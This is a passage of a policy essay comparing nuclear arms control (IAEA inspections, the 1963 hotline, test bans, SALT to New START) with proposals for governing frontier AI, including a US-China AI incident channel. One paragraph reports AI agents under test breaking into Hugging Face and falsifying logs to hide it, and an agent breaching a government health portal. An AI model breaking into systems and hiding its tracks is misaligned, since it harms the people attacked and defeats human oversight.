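In February 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection of those stores, using a right it had not used in Iraq. North Korea refused, and in March announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April. The IAEA had gone from North Korea's first declaration to a formal finding in under a year, before the Additional Protocol existed.

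The Security Council responded with a resolution that asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended the withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. The following spring it unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence of how much plutonium it had made earlier.

The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant and stopped building two larger reactors. In return, it was to receive fuel oil and two power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze, but North Korea did not have to account for its past plutonium until work on the new reactors was well advanced, and the work never got that far.

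The freeze stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment, and the United States and its partners soon cut off the oil. In December North Korea removed the IAEA's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled its inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003. The Board went to the Security Council again in February, but the Council imposed no sanctions until after North Korea tested a nuclear bomb on 9 October 2006.

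Inspectors missed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, and a war fought for other reasons ended it. In North Korea they caught a false declaration almost at once, but the country still built a bomb fourteen years later. The seals and cameras there served their purpose to the last day, because their removal alerted every government to what North Korea was about to do. The Additional Protocol fixed the weakness in detection that Iraq had exposed, but it did not strengthen the penalties for states that carry on after being caught.

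### Who has proposed an IAEA for AI

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The agency would cover only projects above some threshold of capability or compute, and could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said the following month that he favoured the idea of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has suggested an IAEA-like body to watch for unsafe projects, alongside an international research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

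Governments took up part of the idea in 2026. On 21 September, the president of Finland, Alexander Stubb, and the prime minister of Norway, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Twenty-two political leaders endorsed it at launch, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the European Commission. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

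The signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) also quotes their request that UN members explore an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an Indian opinion column, likens this institution to the IAEA. Guterres welcomed the initiative the same day.

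The Call is not binding and creates no agency. It also leaves the thresholds to later negotiation, and they would be hard to set. Eight kilograms of plutonium is a usable threshold because the physics of a bomb does not change. A compute threshold would have to fall as developers learned to train equally capable models with fewer chips, and a capability threshold would depend on tests that also need updating.

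Chips would be easier to account for than the material the IAEA monitors at Rokkasho, because they are separate objects, like fuel assemblies. Inspectors could check a random sample, and a missing chip would not disappear into a measurement error. But a correct count of the declared chips would not reveal an undeclared data centre, and undeclared sites were the problem in Iraq. Inspectors would also need something like the IAEA's study of whole countries, covering stolen or published weights and foreign data centres where developers rent compute.

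### Enforcement, speed and private developers

People who doubt that inspectors could restrain a determined government can point to North Korea. *Going Nuclear?*, by Backovsky and Bryson, defends the IAEA as a model because its staff are independent of member governments, which makes its findings credible. Early in 2003 its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, contradicting the United States. Later searches proved him right, but the United States had already invaded. Iraq is therefore better evidence that inspectors' findings can be trusted than that governments will act on them.

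Detection can still be useful when punishment is unreliable. It gave the United States grounds to negotiate the freeze in North Korea, and it could give governments reason to stop selling chips to a country that breaks an AI agreement.

A harder problem for AI is who would submit to inspection. Most of the IAEA's experience comes from countries that had already promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons plants closed to it. An AI agency that exempted the leading powers in the same way would miss most of the companies it was meant to watch. Backovsky and Bryson consider American leadership essential to the IAEA's success and urge the United States to lead on AI as well. The day after the Call's launch, President Trump told the General Assembly that his government opposed any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times'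 *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Without the United States and China, an agency could still set standards and help other countries test models, but could not verify a limit on frontier training.

The IAEA's slow development is also a reason to worry about AI governance. Governments founded the agency twelve years after Hiroshima, and it took another forty years to gain the powers of the Additional Protocol. Backovsky and Bryson accept that AI can't wait twelve years for an agency, but argue that learning from a mistake is not a bad outcome. That depends on the mistake, and in Iraq the IAEA had time to learn because a war stopped the nuclear programme before it produced a bomb.

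An AI agency could start faster if some rules and institutions were already in place. OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that companies could begin following parts of the future rules voluntarily, and the Call's signatories want to build on existing international bodies. In *Statement* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, welcomed such calls but argued that the urgency demands practical solutions.

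Existing bodies are useful only if governments let them act. France and Canada led the creation of the Global Partnership on AI, launched in 2020, and Bryson served as one of its experts. The first Trump administration insisted that its founding terms rule out work on high-level norms or national defence. Its steering committee read the restriction so broadly that the experts could not study AI governance for three years. Backovsky and Bryson contrast the partnership with the IAEA, which combines technical staff with a political body that can act on their findings.

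The nuclear record is more encouraging on whether an agency built for governments could control private companies, which some critics also doubt. Private companies own many of the world's reactors, as well as the Rokkasho plant. The safeguards agreement binds the state, which must then use its own laws to make the operator keep accounts and admit inspectors. A willing government could do the same with an AI developer.

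Some of the companies might cooperate. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported that the heads of major AI firms asked the United Nations in September 2026 to set controls on their technology. Inspectors would test that willingness more when they asked to see something commercially valuable. The IAEA can protect a plant's trade secrets fairly easily because it mainly needs to know how much material is there. An inspector judging what a model can do would need much closer access to the product itself, and the plant at Tokai held out for years against a smaller intrusion.

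## The 1963 hotline, the nuclear test bans and the US-China talks on AI

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy sent the navy to stop further deliveries and demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, take the missiles away. Khrushchev agreed on 28 October, in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

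Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev fully controlled events. On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American plane without Moscow's approval. The same day American destroyers dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Messages also travelled slowly. A long letter Khrushchev sent on 26 October took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy in full, and Khrushchev gave his final answer over Moscow radio to save time.

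Within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to set up a direct communications link between their capitals and to stop most kinds of nuclear test.

### What the hotline could do

American and Soviet negotiators signed the hotline agreement in Geneva on 20 June 1963, and the link opened on 30 August. It used teleprinters, not the red telephone shown in films. A cable ran from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as backup. Each side wrote in its own language. Written messages gave the recipient time to translate carefully and think before answering.

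The first serious use of the hotline came in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it from a carrier in the Mediterranean. Soviet commanders might have mistaken those planes for an American attack on Egypt, so President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where the planes were going and why.

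The hotline helped in 1967 because neither government wanted to fight the other and each had reason to believe the other's explanations. It was much less useful when the two sides disagreed about something they both understood. In December 1979 President Carter used it to send a sharp protest over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, and they stayed for nine years.

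### Three inspections or seven

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests since 1958. Outside observers could detect most tests without Soviet help, because an explosion in the air spreads radioactive particles that aircraft can collect beyond the country's borders. Underground tests were harder to detect because most of their radioactivity stays in the rock. Other countries have to rely on seismometers, the instruments that record earthquakes.

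An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, while an earthquake happens when two blocks of rock slide past each other. Seismologists can therefore tell them apart by comparing the waves that travel through the earth's interior with the slower ones that travel along its surface. If an earthquake and an explosion produce equally strong interior waves, the earthquake usually produces stronger surface waves. In 1963 the surface waves from small events were often too weak to measure at a distance. A state could also muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. To settle a doubtful case, inspectors would have had to visit the site and look for signs of drilling, sunken ground or escaping radioactive gas.

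By early 1963 Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article on arms control and AI, describes both numbers as political judgments about how much doubt each government could accept, since neither came from a technical expert. But the United States had come down from about 20 in 1960 partly because better data showed fewer Soviet earthquakes that analysts might mistake for explosions.

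The difference between three and seven inspections a year could matter. Suppose the Soviet Union had 50 ambiguous tremors a year, and inspectors chose which ones to visit at random. If one of the 50 was a secret test, three visits would have a 6 percent chance of catching it, and seven would have a 14 percent chance. A weapons programme usually needs several tests. If five of the 50 were secret tests, the chance of visiting at least one would be about 28 percent with three inspections and 55 percent with seven. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious cases. Neither quota would have made detection close to certain, but both would have made a series of secret tests risky.

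The two sides also disagreed about what they had already said. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet official that two to four visits would be enough. Dean said he had told the official eight to ten. Khrushchev later complained that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three on the understanding that the United States would agree, and had then looked foolish. Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, where many members thought even seven visits were too few.

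In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections, and the negotiators turned to a ban on tests that could be detected without them. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow on 5 August, bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allows underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crosses the testing country's borders. It provides for no inspectors, so each party relies on its own national technical means. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, which had alarmed the public in many countries, but it did little to slow the arms race, and the two superpowers went on to conduct well over a thousand underground tests.

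### Did the fear of spying decide it?

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer a general explanation for failures like this one in "Why Arms Control Is So Rare". In Daley's summary, a state needs enough access to judge whether its adversary is complying, but that access can also expose weaknesses the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access reassures one side without endangering the other. Otherwise, two states may fail to agree on a limit that both would prefer to an arms race.

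The 1963 treaty fits this argument well. The parties banned every kind of test that they could monitor from outside and left out the one kind that required on-site inspections. The Soviet Union also had a military reason to fear spying. It had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States, and keeping their locations secret made them harder to destroy in a first strike.

The argument explains less well why the two sides could not agree on a number of inspections between three and seven. Khrushchev had offered three visits, so he had already accepted that some foreign inspectors could enter the country safely. Four more short visits to the sites of tremors would have exposed somewhat more, but probably not enough to change the military balance. Domestic politics and the confusion over Dean's remarks explain that part of the deadlock better. Underground tests also stayed legal for the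 simpler reason that weapons designers in both countries wanted to continue testing. The inspection dispute may have allowed both governments to avoid a conflict with their own armed forces.

### The experiments of 1988

In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting each underground nuclear test to 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. The United States did not ratify it for sixteen years, partly because American officials suspected that some Soviet tests were over the limit.

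The suspicion came largely from geology. Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from an equation of roughly this form:

m = a + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

Here m is the magnitude of the tremor, Y is the explosive yield in kilotons, and a depends on the rock. The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that carries seismic waves efficiently. The rock deep under the American site in Nevada is hotter and absorbs more of their energy. An explosion in Kazakhstan produced a magnitude about 0.35 higher than an equal one in Nevada. An analyst who used the Nevada value of a for a Soviet test would overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or nearly three, so a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 440.

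In 1988 the two governments checked their methods against each other in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet test near Semipalatinsk in September. The American method used a cable in a hole close to the bomb. As the shock wave spread through the rock, it crushed the cable from the bottom up, and instruments on the surface timed how quickly the cable shortened. The speed of the shock wave gave the yield directly, and seismologists could then use that yield to correct their estimates from far away.

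The experiment led to new inspection rules in 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December. For tests planned above 50 kilotons, the other party could measure the yield at the site with its own equipment. The rules also let the host block signals that might reveal the bomb's design. This is a useful reply to Coe and Vaynman because it shows that the amount an inspector learns for a given level of assurance is not fixed. Engineers can sometimes design a measurement that shows whether a party is complying with the treaty and reveals very little else. In this case it took them a quarter of a century, with help from a Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted better relations with Washington.

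### A working network for a treaty not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, bans all nuclear explosions, including those underground. Its plan for a monitoring network provides for 321 stations around the world:

- 170 seismic stations record tremors in the ground.
- 60 infrasound stations listen for sound waves too low for people to hear.
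- 11 hydroacoustic stations listen for explosions in the oceans.
- 80 radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and many also look for radioactive gas.

Seismic stations can quickly locate a tremor and show that it was probably an explosion, and radioactive gas that leaks out later can confirm that the explosion was nuclear. The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which was smaller than one kiloton and took place when the network was only partly built.

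The treaty also settled the old argument over inspection quotas by letting any party request an inspection if it has evidence of a test. At least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council must approve the request, and inspectors could then search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. But no party can request an inspection until the treaty enters into force, which it has never done. Entry into force requires ratification by 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors and took part in the negotiations. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. China has signed but not ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. After Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, nine of the 44 required ratifications were missing.

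American opponents doubted that the network could detect very small or muffled tests, and they worried about keeping old warheads reliable without testing them. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, even though the uncertainty about detection was far smaller than in 1963. Better instruments had reduced the technical problem but had not created the political support that a treaty needed. Some doubt about small tests remains, because a tiny explosion may leave too little trace for distant stations to settle a dispute. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not observing the ban as Washington understood it, which Moscow denied.

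### Rules for ships that met at sea

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with a more routine danger. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships had followed each other closely, cut across each other's paths and aimed guns at each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships two days in a row in the Sea of Japan.

Under the agreement, captains had to keep clear of the other navy's formations, use agreed signals and avoid simulated attacks. Each government reported incidents to the other through its naval attachés, and officers met every year to discuss them. Serious incidents became less common, but in 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, where Moscow disputed their right to pass.

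Neither navy had to give up a ship, stay out of any sea or reveal the position of its submarines. The agreement also needed no inspectors, because the captain of a threatened ship could see for himself whether the other captain was following the rules.

The United States and China have had a similar arrangement since 1998. Officers from the two militaries met under it in Shanghai on 18-20 November 2026, during President Trump's visit to China, and reviewed how well they had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to World Journal's *與川習會同時 美中兩軍上海會晤 磋商海空相遇準則* (2026). These contacts have sometimes been unavailable when tension was high. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan in 2001, American officials spent hours trying to reach their counterparts. In 2022 Beijing suspended several military talks, including this one, to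 protest the US House speaker's visit to Taiwan.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed about AI

The September 2026 arrangement between the United States and China combines a regular dialogue about AI with a channel for reporting incidents. At a meeting in New York that month, American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describing the aim as "moving from opaque to more transparency". Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping endorsed the idea at the White House a few days later. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

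Lonergan notes that the arrangement includes no verification or enforcement, and compares it with the confidence-building measures of the Cold War. Like the 1963 hotline, it is meant to prevent a misunderstanding during a fast-moving emergency. But the governments of 1963 had a fairly clear idea of when they would need to talk, while governments today have yet to agree on what counts as an AI incident.

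Specialists whom VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, interviewed had different events in mind:

| Specialist | What might justify a message |
|---|---|
| Paul Triolo, DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group | An AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country |
| Kyle Chan, Brookings Institution | Serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital |
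| Melanie Sisson, Brookings Institution | Accidents during AI research, or deliberate attacks using AI, with the most serious cases going to the leaders |

A threshold like Triolo's could produce many messages and expose embarrassing security failures. Officials using Chan's threshold might stay silent until after the damage had occurred. Triolo also told VOA that each government would first need to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and would probably need technical staff to handle the reports.

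Even an honest government cannot report an AI incident it does not know about. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models. Nearly 700 agents took part, and they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place on 11-13 July, and OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, Beijing could have spent that week wondering whether the United States had attacked it, and Washington might have denied responsibility in good faith.

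That delay also sets the channel apart from the agreement on ships. A captain could see a violation, but a government usually can't see an AI accident inside a foreign company. If one side decides not to report it, the other may never find out. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods if both sides can protect the sensitive information they exchange. This is a smaller version of the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. A useful warning might have to explain how an agent got past a company's defences, which would also help anyone who wanted to attack that company.

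### The exchange due by November

The two governments had promised a second exchange by November 2026. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the talks to cover ways to test advanced models before release and keep people in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Many observers expected the exchange around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18-19 November. The Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the governments instead confirmed it for 27 November, and that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent had led the first round.

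The Shenzhen meeting added little on AI. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, and Xi called for coordination on AI safety, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The two presidents reached the understanding on military uses of AI outside the AI dialogue. By 21 November, the dialogue had produced the plan for an incident channel and a date for more talks, but no published threshold or procedure for using the channel.

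The first round of the US-China talks on AI took place within the two countries' trade consultations, as China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). This is an unusual setting for a discussion of safety. It gives the talks senior leaders and frequent meetings, but also ties them to arguments over tariffs and chips, whereas the naval officers who met under the 1972 agreement could keep to a narrow professional subject.

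### American doubts and Chinese objections

Some Americans doubt that the talks can go much further. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, said that the September results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He thinks the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept limits. McGuire still sees some value in talking about the risks. The Straits Times reported that Bessent has also defended the talks, while arguing that an American lead is the best protection against cyberattacks that use Chinese models.

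In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day he said that the United States and China could create safeguards together, and added, "Whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence". These statements are compatible if the safeguards are limited to warnings and advice, but not if they slow down the leading country.

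Chinese officials present themselves as the more willing partner. Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reports their position that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI and talks with Washington should rest on respect, fairness and reciprocity. Their main complaint is about American chip restrictions, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the new rules of 16 November. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, says the United States seems to want to share management of the risks while keeping its technological advantage. The Soviet Union made much the same criticism of the Baruch Plan.

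Beijing's position also serves its interests. China gives up little by calling for equality and UN leadership while it is behind, and it might value its secrets more if it took the lead. Lonergan adds that Chinese leaders see AI as a possible danger to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. The two governments could therefore agree to report serious incidents but mean different things by "incident".

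### Do rivals need a shared fright?

A common scare can speed up an agreement between rivals, especially a modest one that is already drafted, but it isn't required. The best evidence that rivals need a scare comes from 1962 and 1963, but even then the Cuban crisis gave both leaders a reason to finish work that officials had already started. People had proposed a hotline before the crisis, and test-ban talks had begun four years earlier. Later agreements needed no comparable shock. A series of collisions led to the naval rules of 1972, and the experiments of 1988 followed a change of policy in Moscow.

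The timing in 2026 also doesn't fit a simple version of the idea. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) records Beijing's announcement on 19 May, almost two months before the Hugging Face breach, that the two presidents had agreed to hold an AI dialogue. Washington made no matching announcement at first, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. By September, American officials were the ones proposing a system for reporting incidents. The breach may have helped change their minds, though the order of events alone can't show that it did. It is the kind of event Triolo would want the channel to cover.

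Whatever its influence, the breach has not frightened the two governments as the Cuban missile crisis did. Kennedy and Khrushchev each faced the possibility that the other would destroy his country within days. In July 2026 one American company's agents attacked another American company, and China was neither the victim nor a suspect. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal, so the danger had crossed a border, but not the one between the United States and China. Each government can still conclude from such incidents that it needs better security at home and a larger lead over the other.

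## Missile treaties between Washington and Moscow, from SALT to the end of New START

In November 1969, the two superpowers began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) to negotiate limits on how many nuclear weapons they could have. Neither the hotline nor the 1963 test ban had set such limits. Washington and Moscow signed two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a later protocol reduced this to one site. The other agreement, known as SALT I, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years.

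The two agreements supported each other. A country with good missile defences might hope to strike first and then shoot down whatever the enemy had left. The enemy would respond by building more missiles, so a freeze on launchers could not have lasted long without limits on defences.

### Why the treaties counted launchers

The SALT I agreements of 1972 provided for no inspectors, so they limited things that satellites could count, such as missile launchers. A launcher is a silo, a submarine's missile tube or a vehicle that fires missiles. Satellites could spot a new silo because it takes many months to dig, and a new missile submarine because it spends years in a known shipyard, but they could not count nuclear warheads, which are small enough to fit in a van. The agreements left the United States with 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union with about 1,600, and set no limit on warheads.

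Mayhew and colleagues also give a military reason, which is that a warhead in a storage bunker can't be used in a surprise attack. The treaties therefore counted missiles, submarines and bombers, and later ones covered warheads through rules for how many each missile or bomber was counted as carrying.

In 1983 American satellites revealed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outwards, because one further inland could help guide a missile defence. The Soviet government claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space, but in 1989 it admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the site.

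### More warheads on each missile

By 1972 the United States was already deploying missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. SALT I did not restrict them. The US Air Force put three warheads on each of 550 missiles, 1,650 in all. The navy refitted 31 submarines, each with 16 launch tubes, to carry a missile that usually held about ten warheads, so 496 launchers carried nearly 5,000 warheads.

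The Soviet Union followed the United States in putting several warheads on each missile in the mid-1970s. It eventually had 308 very large missiles with up to ten warheads each, or up to 3,080 in all, enough to aim two at every American silo with almost a thousand left over. A side that struck first could now hope to destroy several enemy missiles with each one it fired. The danger of a surprise attack had grown even though both countries had obeyed the SALT I freeze on missile launchers.

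Engineers in both countries had started work on MIRVs before 1972, so the freeze did not cause this shift, but the negotiators had failed to stop it. In 1970 Washington proposed a ban on testing MIRVs, with on-site inspections that Moscow would not accept. Moscow proposed a ban on producing them, which satellites could not have verified and which would have let Soviet engineers catch up through testing.

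SALT II, signed in 1979, partly closed the gap. It limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250, of which no more than 1,200 could be launchers for missiles with MIRVs. Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, but each side could follow the other's test flights with radar. The treaty therefore counted every launcher for a type of missile that had been tested with MIRVs toward the 1,200 limit. It never entered into force, though both sides largely kept to its limits until 1986.

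Navies had found ways around numerical limits half a century earlier. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of each country's battleships, but it limited cruisers only to 10,000 tons each, not in number. The naval powers then competed in building cruisers of almost exactly that size.

A cap on the compute used to train an AI model would have a similar weakness. Finke (2026) accepts in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that such a cap would not halt progress, because developers would keep improving their algorithms and training data. If those improvements halved the compute needed for a given result every year, then after five years a developer obeying an unchanged cap could train a model that would have needed 32 times as much compute at the start. If the cap covered only training, the developer could also run many more copies of the model or let each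 one work longer on a problem.

An AI version of SALT II's rule would classify a model by the most dangerous capability it had shown in any test, however much compute was used to train it. Other countries can see a missile test, but a developer can test a model inside a closed data centre. The rule would therefore require some access to the models, which governments would find harder to accept than a count of chips.

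### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. Inspectors watched crews burn them, crush them or blow them up. Each country could first remove and keep the nuclear device and guidance system, so the treaty did not necessarily eliminate any warheads.

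The INF Treaty allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, 15 after three years and 10 after eight. Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors permanently at the gate of one missile factory. The Americans went to Votkinsk, near the Urals, where the plant had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still made the long-range SS-25, which it allowed. Because parts of the two missiles looked much alike, the inspectors measured vehicles leaving the plant and X-rayed missile containers to make sure that no SS-20 was shipped out as an SS-25. Soviet inspectors did similar monitoring at a plant in Utah.

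Violations of a total ban are easier to prove. Once the Soviet Union had destroyed its SS-20s, finding a single one would have proved a violation, whereas under a numerical limit inspectors have to show that the total exceeds the limit. Baker also notes that the superpowers tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before accepting them for the more important long-range ones.

### START and New START

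The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in July 1991, limited each side to 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. The parties exchanged detailed data on their forces, shared measurements from missile test flights, and could make 28 short-notice inspections of the main kinds each year. American inspectors also stayed at the missile plant in Votkinsk. Mayhew and colleagues describe a system that tracked each missile or bomber from when it was first counted under the treaty until it was eliminated or converted. The United States cut up hundreds of old B-52 bombers in the Arizona desert and left the pieces in the open for 90 days so that satellites could photograph them.

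START assigned each type of missile a number of warheads, and inspectors checked that individual missiles carried no more than that. By this count, each side had more than 10,000 warheads in 1990. By December 2001, the United States had 5,949 and Russia had 5,518. The United States had helped pay for much of the dismantling in the former Soviet Union.

New START, in force from February 2011, set lower limits and counted the warheads actually on each missile. It capped deployed weapons and also limited each side to a total of 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026). Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* (2026) reports that each year the parties exchanged data twice and could each make 18 inspections. At a missile base, the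 hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them.

If one missile in ten secretly carried extra warheads, ten random inspections a year would have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one such missile in the first year and about a 96 percent chance over three years.

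The parties deliberately left some gaps in the treaties. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, although a B-52 can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles. Bombers take hours to reach their targets, so they are poorly suited to a surprise attack.

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored the verification in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. START scored highest, at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84 and the INF Treaty at 53.74. The researchers chose the weights behind the scores themselves, so small differences mean little. They conclude that politics explains the strength of verification better than the danger of the weapons does. Washington and Moscow could each demand strict checks because each had as much to fear from cheating, and as much to offer in return, as the other did.

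### How the treaties ended

President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and it left six months later. He said the treaty stopped his government from developing defences against terrorists and hostile smaller states. The withdrawal had nothing to do with undetected cheating. The day after it took effect, Russia abandoned START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several unusual new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as Russia's answer to American missile defences.

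The INF Treaty ended over a Russian missile called the 9M729. American officials said Russia had tested it to more than 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which was legal for a missile meant for ships or aircraft, and had then fired it over shorter distances from a mobile launcher on land. They argued that Russia had used the two kinds of test together to develop a banned missile. Russia said the missile's range was only 480 kilometres and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with launchers in Romania that could fire cruise missiles. The United States withdrew in August 2019.

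According to the United States, the tests began in 2008, but Washington did not publicly accuse Russia until 2014. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the United States had to rely on intelligence to identify the violation. Mayhew and colleagues advise governments to raise such suspicions early and in private, because positions harden once a dispute becomes public. Doing so might have helped with the dispute over the launchers in Romania, which inspectors could have examined. It probably would not have saved the treaty if Russia had already decided it wanted the missile. Washington also had its own reason to leave, since China was not a party and had built many missiles of the banned range.

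Inspections under New START stopped before the treaty's limits expired. The two countries paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to resume them. In the last full exchange of data, in September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, but promised to respect the limits. Without inspections or data, American officials became less sure of Russia's numbers. In early 2025 they judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

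In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year after it expired. The offer included no verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026). President Trump called it a good idea, but the United States had sent no formal reply when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026). That day Trump wrote in a post that Russia was "grossly" violating the treaty (The War Zone, *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*, 2026). Russia had broken the rules on inspections and data, but there was no public evidence that it had far exceeded the warhead limit. Thomas DiNanno, the senior American arms control official, wanted a new agreement on the broader grounds that New START left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and some of its new ones, and that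 China's arsenal was growing outside any limit.

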